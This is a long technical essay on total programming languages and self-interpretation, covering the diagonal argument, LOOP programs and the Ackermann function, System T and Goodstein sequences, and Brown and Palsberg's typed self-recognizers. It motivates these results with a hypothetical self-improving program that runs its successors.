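If the language contains eval, it also contains evil, which has its own code, 666 in McBride's example. Running evil on that code gives evil 666 = 1 + eval 666 666 = 1 + evil 666. No number equals itself plus one, so a total language cannot contain its own eval.

In a language that allows infinite loops, the same definition causes no contradiction, because evil 666 calls itself forever and never returns a number. Ordinary languages can therefore express their own interpreters, but the tradeoff is that they also allow programs that loop forever.

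A total language also leaves out some functions that output only 0 or 1. Let b(n) be 1 if pₙ(n) is 0, and 0 otherwise. Then b differs from every program pₙ on the list at input n, so no program in the language computes it, though some total program does.

### What the argument assumes

The proof requires only that programs in the language can take program codes as input, use an input twice, and add one to a result. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) extends the theorem to any class of total computable functions that can express operations like "+1".

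Programs are easy to code as numbers, since a computer already stores a text file as one long number. *Recursion Theory I* (Nedzelsky, 2026) numbers the primitive recursive functions so that every whole number stands for some program. Each number unpacks into a tag and two smaller numbers. The tag's remainder on division by 7 selects one of four basic functions or one of three ways to combine two programs, and the smaller numbers are the codes of the programs to combine. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked Nedzelsky's proof that the interpreter for this numbering is not primitive recursive.

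The diagonal argument uses an input twice, which some typed languages restrict. If the type of a program's code depends on the type of the program, the type rules may also reject the step in which a program receives its own code, and the argument then fails.

The list of programs must also be computable for d to be computable. For a list of all total programs, d is still a total function that differs from everything on the list, but no algorithm can produce the list, so no program computes d.

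Adding the missing interpreter to the language produces a new language that lacks an interpreter for itself. For example, one could give LOOP a new instruction that runs the LOOP program with number X on input Y and stores the result in Z. Every program would still halt, because the new instruction runs only programs of the original language, and a checker could still recognize the programs from their text. The argument therefore applies to the extended language too. McBride concludes that there is no largest class of recognizably terminating programs.

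### Nested loops and the Ackermann function

LOOP programs themselves form a series of larger and larger classes, according to how deeply their loops are nested. Meyer and Ritchie measure the classes with a sequence of fast-growing functions:

```
f₀(x)   = x + 1 if x is 0 or 1, and x + 2 otherwise
fₙ₊₁(x) = the result of applying fₙ x times, starting from 1
```

For x above 0, f₁(x) is 2x, f₂(x) is 2^x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x 2s. After that the values soon become hard to describe. For example, f₄(3) is 65,536, and f₄(4) is a tower of 65,536 2s.

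A LOOP program with k instructions and loops nested at most n deep runs for no more steps than the number obtained by applying fₙ to its largest input k times. Each program has a fixed k, but fₙ₊₁(x) applies fₙ a total of x times, so fₙ₊₁ eventually exceeds this bound. Each step can raise the program's largest number by only one, so its output cannot be much larger than its running time. Computing fₙ₊₁ therefore requires loops nested at least n + 1 deep, and n + 1 levels are enough.

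Each level can also be divided further. Damnjanovic (1994), in *Elementary Functions and LOOP Programs*, splits the functions that need at most two nested loops into a series of sublevels, and proves that a single function two sublevels up can enumerate all the functions of a given sublevel.

Every LOOP program has some fixed depth, so LOOP cannot compute a function that needs more depth as its input grows. Wilhelm Ackermann published the best-known example in 1928. Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, gives the usual modern version, a function A(m, n) with three cases:

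- When m is 0, the value is one more than n.
- When n is 0 but m is not, the value is the same as that of A(m − 1, 1).
- When neither is 0, one first computes k = A(m, n − 1), and the value is then A(m − 1, k).

For example, A(2, 1) = A(1, A(2, 0)) = A(1, A(1, 1)) = A(1, 3) = 5. Every call lowers the first input, or keeps it the same and lowers the second, so the function is total. Its first values are:

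| m | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65536 − 3 | 2^(2^65536) − 3 |

The number A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The number of digits in A(4, 3) is itself a number with 19,729 digits or so.

From row 2 on, the rows are Meyer and Ritchie's functions with a small shift:

```
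A(m, n) = fₘ₋₁(n + 3) − 3
```

This gives a short proof that A is not primitive recursive. Suppose a LOOP program with loops nested k deep computed A. Fixing its first input at k + 2 and adding 3 to its output requires no new loops, so the result would be a program for fₖ₊₁(n + 3) with loops still nested k deep. But this function grows at least as fast as fₖ₊₁, which already grows too fast for such a program to compute.

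LOOP can compute any single row of the table. Row 3 takes two nested loops, row 4 takes three, and so on. But no single LOOP program can compute every row, taking the row number as an input.

### System T and Goodstein sequences

LOOP cannot compute the Ackermann function because its registers hold only numbers. Turner points out that the result does not carry over to languages in which functions are values too. There, a program can build each row of the table from the one before:

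```
row 0       = λn. n + 1
row (m + 1) = repeat (row m)

repeat g 0       = g 1
repeat g (n + 1) = g (repeat g n)
```

Both definitions call themselves only on a part of their input, as Turner's rule requires. Unlike a LOOP program, row returns a function. According to Carneiro, the Ackermann function is not primitive recursive because primitive recursion on numbers cannot build a function as its result. The first description of the Ackermann function appeared in the 1920s in David Hilbert's discussion of recursion on functions, and on functions of functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Recursive Functions*.

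System T, which Kurt Gödel published in 1958, allows this kind of recursion at every type built from numbers and functions. A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that some program for the function halts on every input. System T can compute exactly the functions that are provably total in Peano arithmetic, which consists of the basic facts about addition and multiplication plus induction for every statement about whole numbers that can be written in its language.

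The primitive recursive functions match a weaker theory in the same way. That theory allows induction only for statements that some number has a property a LOOP program can check. One such statement is "some number encodes a complete record of this program halting on input n."

System T can compute every function that most mathematicians ever meet, but it does miss some with simple definitions. One comes from a process that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract one. Then write the result with powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract one, and continue with larger and larger bases. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins:

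```
4   = 2^2
26  = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2
41  = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1
60  = 2·5² + 2·5
83  = 2·6² + 6 + 5
109 = 2·7² + 7 + 4
```

This sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it too reaches 0, after about 7 × 10^121,210,694 terms. Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. The proof replaces the base in each line with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the whole numbers past infinity while keeping them in order. The lines above become:

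```
ω^ω
ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2
ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1
ω²·2 + ω·2
ω²·2 + ω + 5
ω²·2 + ω + 4
```

Raising the base does not change these expressions, because every base is replaced by ω. Subtracting one makes them smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

Goodstein's function takes a starting number and returns the length of its sequence. A short program computes it by following the sequence and counting. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that the sequence ends for every starting number. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, since that is a finite calculation. The function grows faster than every function that Peano arithmetic proves total, so no program in System T computes it.

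### Polymorphism and modern proof assistants

System F goes much further. Its functions are those provably total in second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, so System F can compute Goodstein's function. Turner says that his proposed language could also reach System F's level, depending on the rules for checking polymorphic functions. F-omega matches theories that also cover sets of sets, and so on.

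Lean is stronger still. With its usual axioms, it can prove every statement about whole numbers that standard set theory can prove, and it accepts a recursive function when given a proof that the recursion ends. It can therefore express every computable function that standard set theory can prove total. The diagonal argument produces computable total functions that Lean cannot express, but few people have needed one for any other purpose.

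Carneiro cites work by Dominique Larchey-Wendling showing that every recursive function that can be proved total in Rocq has a corresponding function in Rocq. This does not contradict the limit described above, because the diagonal function for Rocq cannot be proved total in Rocq.

A theory can prove more functions total only if it makes stronger assumptions, so a designer who wants a total language to express more functions has to trust a stronger theory. Someone who doubts second-order arithmetic, for example, has less reason to believe that every System F program halts than that every LOOP program does.

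### Simulating a program with a clock

Running time is a better guide to how much a total language loses than the names of the missing functions. Suppose P is a program in any language, t is a primitive recursive function, and P always halts on input x within t(x) steps. Then the function that P computes is primitive recursive, even if P uses loops that LOOP does not allow.

The proof is a LOOP program that simulates P with a clock:

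```
T = t(X)
set up P's starting state on input X
LOOP T
  carry out one step of P, unless P has already halted
END
return P's output
```

A LOOP program can run the first line because t is primitive recursive. It can also simulate each step of P, because a step changes P's state by a simple rule. After T rounds P must have halted, so its output is ready.

Meyer and Ritchie give a version for programs made of numbered instructions. Each instruction gets a flag, a register holding 0 or 1. At the start, only the first instruction's flag is on. In every round, the simulator goes through the instructions in order and skips those whose flag is off. When a flag is on, the simulator carries out that instruction and turns on the flag of the instruction P would execute next. The simulator needs only two nested loops, an outer one for the clock and an inner one for testing flags.

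Turner's recursion rule excludes quicksort as it is usually written, but it doesn't exclude the function that quicksort computes. Quicksort takes at most about n² comparisons to sort n items, so a LOOP program can compute a suitable bound on the number of steps, simulate quicksort for that many steps and return the sorted list.

The same method can reduce the depth of a LOOP program. If a program with a hundred nested loops finishes within 2^x steps, or even 2^(2^x), Meyer and Ritchie's theorem shows that two nested loops are enough to compute the same function. More generally, for any n from 2 up, loops nested n deep can compute a function if and only if some LOOP program computes it in a number of steps bounded by applying fₙ a fixed number of times to the input.

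The converse of the result about clocks also holds. Adding the instruction T = T + 1 after each assignment in a LOOP program makes the program count its own steps, so its running time is a primitive recursive function. A function is therefore primitive recursive exactly when some program computes it in primitive recursive time.

So every program for a missing function, in any language, must exceed every primitive recursive time limit on infinitely many inputs. (If it exceeded some limit on only finitely many, raising the limit for those inputs would produce one it never exceeded.) This holds even for the function b, whose outputs are only 0 and 1. The Ackermann function takes this long to compute because its outputs are so large. A LOOP program can check a proposed value y of A(m, n), because it can use y to work out how long the calculation could take if y is correct.

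Stronger total languages leave out functions in the same way. If a language contains the primitive recursive functions and lets one program pass its result to another, it can compute a time limit and then simulate a program for that long. For example, a function is missing from System T only if every program for it runs longer than every time limit System T can compute. Meyer and Ritchie observe that a language able to describe arbitrarily complex computations must also be able to describe infinite ones, so a total language must limit the complexity of the computations it can describe.

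The argument shows that a suitable LOOP program exists, but an improver has to know a bound to write it. The improver could choose an enormous bound to be safe, but LOOP has no instruction for leaving a loop early, so the clock would keep counting long after P had finished.

### Why an improver might want the missing interpreter

No physical computer could compute a missing function on every input. Any computation that can finish before the stars burn out takes fewer than some fixed number of steps, and a constant time limit is primitive recursive. An improver therefore loses nothing by being unable to compute Ackermann's or Goodstein's function on inputs where the computation would take longer than that.

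The interpreter is different because it is useful on easy inputs. It exceeds every time limit in the class only because some of the programs it can run are extremely slow. On an ordinary successor, it takes roughly as long as the successor, plus some overhead. An improver has good reasons to run a successor before proposing it, such as testing it on old problems or comparing the successor's answers with its own. If the improver and successor belong to the same total class, the improver can contain a routine that runs this particular successor, but not one that runs whatever successor it might write.

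Giving an interpreter fuel, a limit on how long it can run, comes close to solving this problem. Carneiro defines such an interpreter for all computable functions and proves in Lean that it is primitive recursive. A single LOOP program can therefore run any program for a limited time.

LOOP therefore lacks only a way to compute enough fuel for every LOOP program. The amount depends on the program's nesting depth n, its length k and its largest input x. If n is fixed and at least 2, roughly fₙ₊₁(k + x) steps are enough, so an interpreter for programs of that depth needs only one more level of nesting. If the interpreter has to read n from the program's text, the fuel it needs grows like the Ackermann function.

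Nedzelsky's proof shows the same gap in a different way. It defines a table of results for primitive recursive programs and builds it in stages. Each stage applies a simple rule to one program and one input, adding the result if the table already holds the intermediate results it depends on. A LOOP program can build the table up to any given stage, but no LOOP program can compute, for every program and input, how many stages it takes for the result to appear.

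A fixed amount of fuel, meaning a limit on the number of steps, may be enough for testing successors. A successor that needs more than 10^15 steps for a routine problem is probably a bad one, even if it would eventually finish. Totality also makes the result easier to interpret, because a program that runs out of fuel must be slow rather than stuck in an infinite loop. However, the test may end without an answer, and the improver may reject a slow successor that would have been good enough to justify the extra time.

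Turner suggests two other ways to work without the interpreter. One is a series of languages in which each can express the interpreters of those below it, like the hierarchy of universes in constructive type theory. A human programmer can move to a higher language when necessary, but this is harder for a chain of successors. An improver written in a higher language can run any successor written in a lower one, but that successor cannot run every program in its own language. Each generation that keeps the ability to run all its candidates must therefore choose them from a lower language than its own.

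Turner's other suggestion is to use a compiler, which translates a program into machine code without running it. Translation halts even if the program is very slow, and the diagonal argument does not prevent a total language from expressing its own compiler. Turner considers this far more important in practice than an interpreter. An improver could compile a successor and leave the hardware to run it, which is enough to replace itself. If the improver needs the successor's answers before the replacement, something outside it has to run the compiled program and return them.

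## How a typed total language can interpret itself

Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, wrote an interpreter for F-omega, a typed total language, in F-omega itself. Many researchers had assumed that the diagonal argument ruled out such self-interpreters, a belief now known as the normalization barrier. In that argument, a program's code is a number, so any program can receive any code as input, including its own. In Brown and Palsberg's construction, by contrast, the type of a program's code depends on the type of the program.

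Brown and Palsberg's interpreter for F-omega is a self-recognizer, meaning that it turns the representation of any program in its own language back into that program, which can then run. A self-reducer instead evaluates the represented program and returns a representation of the answer. Érdi (2015), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, a talk about their paper, illustrates the difference with programs represented as text. Given the text "3 + 5", a self-recognizer produces the program 3 + 5, while a self-reducer produces the text "8".

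### Typed code before 2016

Lisp programmers have long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp, usually with a table of variables and their current values. This is awkward in a typed language because the values have different types, so the table has no obvious type. Pfenning and Lee, in *LEAP*, removed the table by using the interpreting language's variables to represent those of the interpreted program.

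They also needed a type for programs. A list of numbers is easy to describe in System F because removing its first item leaves another list of numbers. Programs are harder to describe because a program's parts can have different types from the whole. A program of type β may consist of a function of type α → β and an input of type α, where α can be any type, so a description of the programs of one type has to mention programs of every other type.

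Pfenning and Lee handled this with functions from types to types. System F lacks these, so they represented it in a slightly larger fragment of F-omega that has them. Kinds classify types as types classify programs. Ordinary types have one kind, and functions from types to types have others. To represent the whole of F-omega, Pfenning and Lee needed polymorphism over kinds, which F-omega lacks. They answered "Almost" to the question of whether a typed language can interpret itself.

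*Metacircularity in the polymorphic λ-calculus* (1991) concluded that representing System F in itself "seems to be impossible". This conclusion was based on a failed attempt with the usual encoding, not a proof. It looked as though every typed language might need a stronger one to represent it.

Rendel, Ostermann and Hofer ended this regress in *Typed Self-Representation* (2009) with an extension of F-omega that can represent its own programs. They conceded that the representations were still of limited use for writing programs that manipulate programs, and conjectured that representing kind-polymorphic programs would require a still higher form of polymorphism. Brown and Palsberg's *Self-Representation in Girard's System U* (2015) disproved this by showing that System U, which adds kind polymorphism to F-omega, can represent all of its own programs. System U was also the first typed calculus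 with decidable type checking to have a self-representation.

Neither calculus is strongly normalizing, so the normalization barrier remained. When someone posted the System U paper on the forum LessWrong as a promising basis for self-optimizing AI, one commenter replied that it would help self-modifying reasoners only if some of its programs could serve as proofs and those programs always halted. System U does not meet this condition because it is inconsistent as a logic, whereas every F-omega program halts.

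### The conditions on a representation

Write ⌜e⌝ for the representation of a term e, and unquote for the self-recognizer. Brown and Palsberg's definition requires the following for all well-typed terms:

- ⌜e⌝ is in normal form.
- Different terms have different representations (apart from the names of variables).
- unquote ⌜e⌝ reduces to e.

Without the condition on normal forms, every term could represent itself, and unquote could be the identity function. Ding and Zhang explain that the condition on different terms rules out another shortcut, representing each term by its normal form. Then 3 + 5 and 8 would have the same representation, and producing a program's code would require running the program first.

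Quoting, the operation that turns e into ⌜e⌝, cannot be a program in F-omega, because such a program must give the same result for 3 + 5 as for 8, and quoting must give different results. Quoting therefore happens outside the language, on the text of the term. The definition doesn't require quoting to be computable, though it is in Brown and Palsberg's constructions.

### Where the diagonal argument breaks down

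The closest thing to the diagonal function in a typed calculus is this term:

```
d = λx. λy. (unquote x) x
```

It takes a representation x, recovers the program and gives that program its own representation as input. The unused variable y does the work of the "+1" in the numerical version. Suppose that one could apply d to its own representation:

```
d ⌜d⌝ → λy. (unquote ⌜d⌝) ⌜d⌝
      → λy. d ⌜d⌝
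```

Every typed term of F-omega has exactly one normal form. If v is the normal form of d ⌜d⌝, these steps show that λy. v is also its normal form. But λy. v is longer than v, so they cannot be the same. Therefore, either unquote does not exist or d ⌜d⌝ has no type.

It turns out that d ⌜d⌝ has no type, and one can see how this happens by trying to give it one. Let Exp τ be the type of representations of programs of type τ. In (unquote x) x, the variable x has to represent a function that accepts x as input. The polymorphic identity function accepts anything, and its type is

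```
I = ∀α. α → α
```

So let x have type Exp I. Then unquote x has type I, and with α set to Exp I it can take x as input and return it. This gives d itself a perfectly good type, where τ is whatever type one picks for y:

```
d   : Exp I → τ → Exp I
⌜d⌝ : Exp (Exp I → τ → Exp I)
```

The function d accepts only inputs of type Exp I, the type for codes of the identity function. The code of d has a different type, so the type checker rejects d ⌜d⌝. No other type for x would work either, because any typed version of d ⌜d⌝ would be an F-omega term without a normal form, and every typed F-omega term has a normal form.

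With numbers as codes, nothing blocks this step, so the theorem about numbered programs still holds for F-omega.

Removing one proof of impossibility does not show that a self-recognizer exists. For that, Brown and Palsberg had to write one.

### A self-recognizer from guarded applications

Their simplest construction is short enough to work through in full. Take a function that ignores its second input, and apply it to the identity function. With types left out, this is

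```
(λx. λy. x) (λz. z)
```

This term reduces in one step to λy. λz. z, so it cannot represent itself. The step is possible because a function stands directly in front of its input. Brown and Palsberg prevent it by putting a call to an unknown function, id, around the function in every application. They then make id an input of the whole term:

```
λid. (id (λx. λy. x)) (λz. z)
```

The evaluator cannot carry out the call to id because id is a variable, and until that call returns there is no function to apply to λz. z. The representation is therefore in normal form, although it still contains the whole program.

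To recover the program, unquote supplies the real identity function:

```
unquote = λq. q (λv. v)
```

Applied to the representation, it gives:

```
(λq. q (λv. v)) (λid. (id (λx. λy. x)) (λz. z))
→ (λid. (id (λx. λy. x)) (λz. z)) (λv. v)
→ ((λv. v) (λx. λy. x)) (λz. z)
→ (λx. λy. x) (λz. z)
```

The last line is the original term, which still has one step of evaluation left. Different terms also have different representations, as required, because quoting only adds guards to the text. For example, the normal form λy. λz. z contains no applications, so its representation is λid. λy. λz. z, which differs from the one above.

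The types work because id is polymorphic. A program may apply functions of many different types, and a single id has to guard all of them. Each guard in the full notation states the type of the function it guards. If z has type τ and y has type σ, the representation is

```
λid:(∀α. α → α).
  id [(τ → τ) → σ → τ → τ] (λx:τ→τ. λy:σ. x) (λz:τ. z)
```

where the square brackets hold the type that replaces α. F-omega also has terms that take types as inputs, and the construction guards those applications in the same way. A program of type τ then always has a representation of type (∀α. α → α) → τ, and unquote has the type

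```
∀α. ((∀β. β → β) → α) → α
```

Because α can be any type, it can be the type of unquote itself. The self-recognizer is a term like any other, with its own representation:

```
⌜unquote⌝ = λid. λq. id q (λv. v)
```

Applying unquote to this gives back unquote. So the language's interpreter can interpret itself, and this too comes to an end.

The same construction works in System F, where self-representation had seemed impossible to Pfenning and Lee. The web tutorial *System F* includes a version that anyone can run. Its self-recognizer is one line of System F, but its quoting routine is much longer and is written in Haskell. The routine has to work out the type of every function it guards, so even this simple form of quoting involves type checking.

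If an improver's possible successors all have one type S, the improver can contain unquote and use it to run any successor that arrives as a value of type Exp S. This partly makes up for the lack of an interpreter. The improver needs no separate halting check, because every well-typed value of type Exp S yields a program of type S, and every program in F-omega halts. But something must first put the successor into this form, and if a quoting routine outside the language does this, the designer has to trust that routine too.

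This can look like a trick because unquote does so little. Andrej Bauer pointed out in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), on the blog Mathematics and Computation, that the definition admits self-interpreters for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. However, Brown and Palsberg went beyond this construction.

### A representation for more than one operation

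Verkleij notes that the guarded representation can only return the original program, because its type allows it to accept nothing but a polymorphic identity function. An improver would want to do more with a successor's code, such as measure it, inspect its structure or transform it.

Brown and Palsberg's main construction replaces id with four unknown functions, one for each way of building a term in F-omega. Two of them, abs and app, stand for functions and applications. The other two, tabs and tapp, stand for terms that take a type as input and for the application of such terms to types. The example uses only abs and app, so with the other two and the types left out, its representation is:

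```
λabs. λapp. app (abs (λx. abs (λy. x))) (abs (λz. z))
```

As before, the unknown functions keep the term from reducing. But now there is a choice about what to supply for them, and each choice gives a different operation. These are simplified versions of three that the representation supports:

| Operation | abs f | app m n | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| unquote | f | m n | (λx. λy. x) (λz. z) |
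| isAbs (is the term a function as written?) | true | false | false |
| size | 1 + f 1 | 1 + m + n | 6 |

To compute the size, abs passes 1 to the body of the function as the variable's size. The representation of λz. z therefore gives 1 + 1 = 2. The inner function λy. x also gives 2, so λx. λy. x gives 3, and the application gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The total is the number of variables, functions and applications in the term, not counting the variable names after each λ.

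The isAbs operation returns false for the example but true for its normal form, λy. λz. z. An F-omega program can tell the two terms apart only if it receives their representations, because the terms themselves have the same value.

The difficulty is giving all these operations a common type. Running size on any part of a program produces a number, whereas unquote produces something whose type depends on the part. Brown and Palsberg's solution is a function on types, F, where F α is the type of result that an operation produces for a part of type α. For unquote, F α is α. For size it is always the type of numbers, and for isAbs always the type of truth values. The unknown functions then have these types, for all α and β:

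```
abs : (F α → F β) → F (F α → F β)
app : F (F α → F β) → F α → F β
```

A representation works for every type function F, so one can write it before choosing which operation to apply to it. The representation's type is the program's type with F applied to every part. For the polymorphic identity function, ∀α. α → α becomes F (∀α. F (F α → F α)). A type checker can therefore recover the program's type from the representation's type, whichever operation someone applies later.

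F-omega makes such copying delicate because its types can contain functions and applications. Two types that look different may be equal once evaluated, and a program may rely on this. If their encoded versions were not equal too, quoting could turn a well-typed program into an ill-typed representation. Verkleij's thesis rules this out by proving that whenever one type evaluates to another, the encoded version of the first evaluates to the encoded version of the second.

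Polymorphic terms need extra functions because a term of type ∀α. τ can be applied to infinitely many types, and α may be of any kind. For each application to a type, tapp receives a function that carries out that application, so tapp itself never has to handle the type. For each term that takes a type, tabs receives a function that can remove the ∀. The size operation needs this function because the size of such a term initially has type ∀α. Nat, which means it takes a type and returns a number that doesn't depend on that type.

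Érdi points out that F applies only to ordinary types, never to functions on types, so its definition does not have to range over kinds. Pfenning and Lee had needed kind polymorphism, which F-omega lacks, to represent F-omega. The richer representation does not readily work in System F, which has no functions on types, but the guarded one does.

### Transforming a program into continuation-passing style

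The representation also supports a check for whether a term is in normal form and a transformation into continuation-passing style. In this style, a program takes an extra input k, called the continuation, which represents the rest of the computation, and passes its value to k instead of returning it. For example, the number 3 becomes λk. k 3. Compilers use this style because it makes the order of evaluation explicit.

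A simple version of the transformation fits the types above. If r is the type of the final result, one can take

```
F α     = (α → r) → r
abs f   = λk. k f
app m n = λk. m (λg. g n k)
```

A function is already a value, so abs passes it to the continuation. For an application, the new program runs m to get a function g, then calls g with the input n and the continuation k. The type F (F α → F β) has F inside F because a transformed function takes a transformed input and produces a transformed output, and the function itself also arrives through a continuation.

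The transformation is a single F-omega term that works on the representation of every F-omega program. Type checking it once therefore establishes that its output is always well-typed, and so always halts. An improver could apply a transformation of this sort to any successor without checking that each result always halts. Showing that the new program gives the same answers as the old one requires a separate proof.

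### Evaluating code into code

All the operations so far work through a program part by part and combine the results. Evaluation is harder because one step can create a program that was not part of the old one. In *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, Brown and Palsberg (2017) constructed the first self-reducer for a language with polymorphic types, which they call a "self-evaluator". This required a larger calculus than F-omega.

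Érdi (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, a second talk, builds up to their construction from a small evaluator for the simply typed calculus. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
eval (App m n) = case eval m of
                   Abs f → eval (f n)
                   m'    → App m' n
eval e         = e
```

Here App and Abs are labels on pieces of data. The running example is now

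```
App (Abs (λx. Abs (λy. x))) (Abs (λz. z))
```

The evaluator first evaluates the term in function position, which is already an Abs. It takes out the function f = λx. Abs (λy. x) and applies it to Abs (λz. z), which gives Abs (λy. Abs (λz. z)). This represents λy. λz. z, so the evaluator has turned the program's code into the code of its value.

Giving eval a type takes more work. Suppose App m n represents a program of type t. Then, for some type s, m represents a function of type s → t and n represents an input of type s. When eval m returns Abs f, the function f may appear to have different input and output types, say t1 and t2. The representation includes a proof that t1 → t2 and s → t are the same type. To apply f to n, the evaluator needs to extract a proof that t1 and s are the same type from this proof.

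F-omega has no way to do this, even though it looks obvious. In F-omega, a proof that types A and B are equal is a function that converts G A into G B for every function G on types. A G that picked out only the input side of a function type would work, but F-omega's functions on types can only build new types from the types they are given, not take those types apart.

Brown and Palsberg therefore added case analysis on types, which lets one define a function on types, Input, that maps t1 → t2 to t1. Given any function H on types, let G A be H (Input A). The existing proof that t1 → t2 equals s → t converts G (t1 → t2) into G (s → t), so it converts H t1 into H s. Since this works for every H, it proves that t1 and s are equal. The case analysis happens only in types, during type checking, so programs do not inspect types while they run.

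The other addition is recursive types. The data that eval works on has roughly this form:

```
data Exp t = Abs (Exp t1 -> Exp t2)
           | App (Exp (s -> t)) (Exp s)
```

Exp appears here as the input of a function stored inside an Exp value. Turner's rule on data types forbids this because types like Knot allow programs that never halt. Érdi shows that the recursive types in the 2017 calculus are enough to define a general fixed-point operator, which lets any function call itself without restriction. The evaluator uses this operator for its recursion, so Brown and Palsberg did not have to add recursion separately.

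The 2017 calculus is therefore not strongly normalizing. Type checking is still decidable, because evaluating a type always halts, even though running a program may not. After extending the case analysis to polymorphic and recursive types, Brown and Palsberg could represent and evaluate every program of the calculus in the calculus itself. This gives a self-improving system typed tools for working on its own code, but a successor written in the calculus is no longer guaranteed to halt.

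*Jones-Optimal Partial Evaluation by Specialization-Safe Normalization* (Brown and Palsberg, 2018) presents a partial evaluator in the same calculus. A partial evaluator takes a program and part of its input and produces a version of the program specialized to that input. This one can be applied to itself, and its type guarantees that the code it generates is type-correct. It is also "Jones-optimal", which means, roughly, that specializing a self-interpreter to a program removes all the overhead of interpretation. That is close to what people hope a self-optimizing program could do, but here too there is no guarantee of halting.

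Whether a strongly normalizing calculus can have a self-reducer depends on what one is willing to count. Verkleij gives a construction that meets the definition almost for free, provided the calculus has pairs and a suitable representation to start from. The new representation of a term is a pair containing the old representation of the term and the old representation of its normal form. The self-reducer copies the second item into both positions:

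```
reduce (a, b) = (b, b)
```

For 3 + 5, this turns ("3 + 5", "8") into ("8", "8"), which is the correct representation of 8. It works because every term in such a calculus has a normal form, so the quoting routine can always compute one and store it in advance, leaving reduce nothing to evaluate. Verkleij considers extra requirements, such as carrying out single steps, but the quoting routine could store those results too. He concludes that either the definition is faulty or having a self-reducer reveals little about a calculus.

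In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) wrote that nobody had yet produced a self-reducer, which does the evaluation itself, for a strongly normalizing language. His own program for System T runs on fuel, so it reaches the normal form only if the supply is large enough. He found that working with structured data in System T produced huge, unreadable terms, and he designed Primrose, a language that compiles to System T.

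## What a total language still cannot do with its own programs

The self-recognizer for F-omega works because the type of a program's code depends on the type of the program. Several impossibility results still hold for codes that have the same type whatever program they represent, such as plain text.

### One type for all programs

Andrej Bauer worked out what goes wrong in a 2016 note for his blog, Mathematics and Computation. Suppose a total language represents every program as a number and has a self-recognizer, unquote, for each type of program. Take any function f from a type τ to itself, and define:

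```
g = λx. f (unquote x x)
```

Here x is a number. The self-recognizer turns it into a function from numbers to τ, and that function then takes x as its input. So g is also a function from numbers to τ, and unquote works on its code ⌜g⌝. Now let a be unquote ⌜g⌝ ⌜g⌝:

```
a = unquote ⌜g⌝ ⌜g⌝
  = g ⌜g⌝
  = f (unquote ⌜g⌝ ⌜g⌝)
  = f a
```

So a is a fixed point of f, a value that f leaves unchanged. Since f could be any function, every function in the language has a fixed point. But "add one" has none, so a total language cannot have such self-recognizers.

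A commenter on Bauer's post noticed that McBride's evil program is g with "add one" in place of f. Bauer's version assumes less about the codes, since they need not be numbers and no program has to be able to compute them. Verkleij extends the theorem to every typed calculus that contains the simply typed one and in which every program has a normal form. In any such calculus, a self-recognizer is impossible if all codes have the same type, whether they are numbers, strings or syntax trees.

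Some of these calculi have no built-in numbers, so the contradiction has to come from another function. One that works is λh. λf. f (h f). A fixed point Y of this function satisfies

```
Y f = f (Y f)
```

for every f, which makes it an operator for unrestricted recursion. If f is a variable, the normal form of Y f would have to be f applied to that same normal form, and no finite term is a part of itself. Adding an interpreter for plain codes to a total language would therefore bring back the infinite loops that the language was designed to exclude.

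Another commenter, Dan Christensen, said that Bauer's theorem confirms the common belief about total languages, but only under an assumption that people usually leave out. He quoted a blog post's claim that System T has no interpreter within itself and that the limitation "extends to any total language whatever." F-omega, with its typed codes, is a counterexample.

### How complex a code's type has to be

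Bauer also proved that in System T a code's type must be at least as complex as the type of the program it represents. He measures complexity by a level:

```
level(Nat)   = 0
level(ρ → σ) = the larger of level(ρ) + 1 and level(σ)
```

Functions from numbers to numbers have level 1, and functions that take such functions as input have level 2. The measure is useful because System T can store any value in a type of the same or a higher level and recover it later. For example, it can store the number 5 as the function that always returns 5 and recover it by applying that function to 0.

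Now suppose that programs of type τ have codes of type C, and that C has a lower level than τ. The type C → τ then has the same level as τ, so there is a function s that stores values of type C → τ in τ and a function r that recovers them. For any f from τ to τ, define:

```
g = λx. f (r (unquote x) x)
n = ⌜s g⌝
a = r (unquote n) n
```

The function g has type C → τ, so s g has type τ and its code n has type C. The calculation then goes much as before:

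```
a = r (unquote n) n
  = r (s g) n
  = g n
  = f (r (unquote n) n)
  = f a
```

Every function on τ would therefore have a fixed point. But every type in System T is either Nat or a function type that eventually returns a number, so one can always write a function on τ that adds one to the final result and has no fixed point.

Text has level 0 because a text is a number, so no self-recognizer in System T can work on the texts of programs that take input. A more elaborate type cannot represent all programs either, because the levels of programs have no upper limit. Verkleij states a similar bound for other typed calculi. The guarded representation of F-omega is consistent with this bound, because the code of a program of type τ has type (∀α. α → α) → τ, which contains τ.

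### Codes that already contain the answer

The bound still allows codes that nobody would call useful. Bauer used some to build his self-interpreter for System T, and admitted that he had "abused the definition". He made each program's code a pair, consisting of the number of its text and its value. The code of 3 + 5, for example, pairs the number of the text "3 + 5" with 8. Different programs have different codes because their texts differ, and unquote only has to return the second item. Here it returns 8 rather than the unevaluated program 3 + 5, which meets a version of the definition that requires only an equal value. For a program that is a function, the second item is the function itself.

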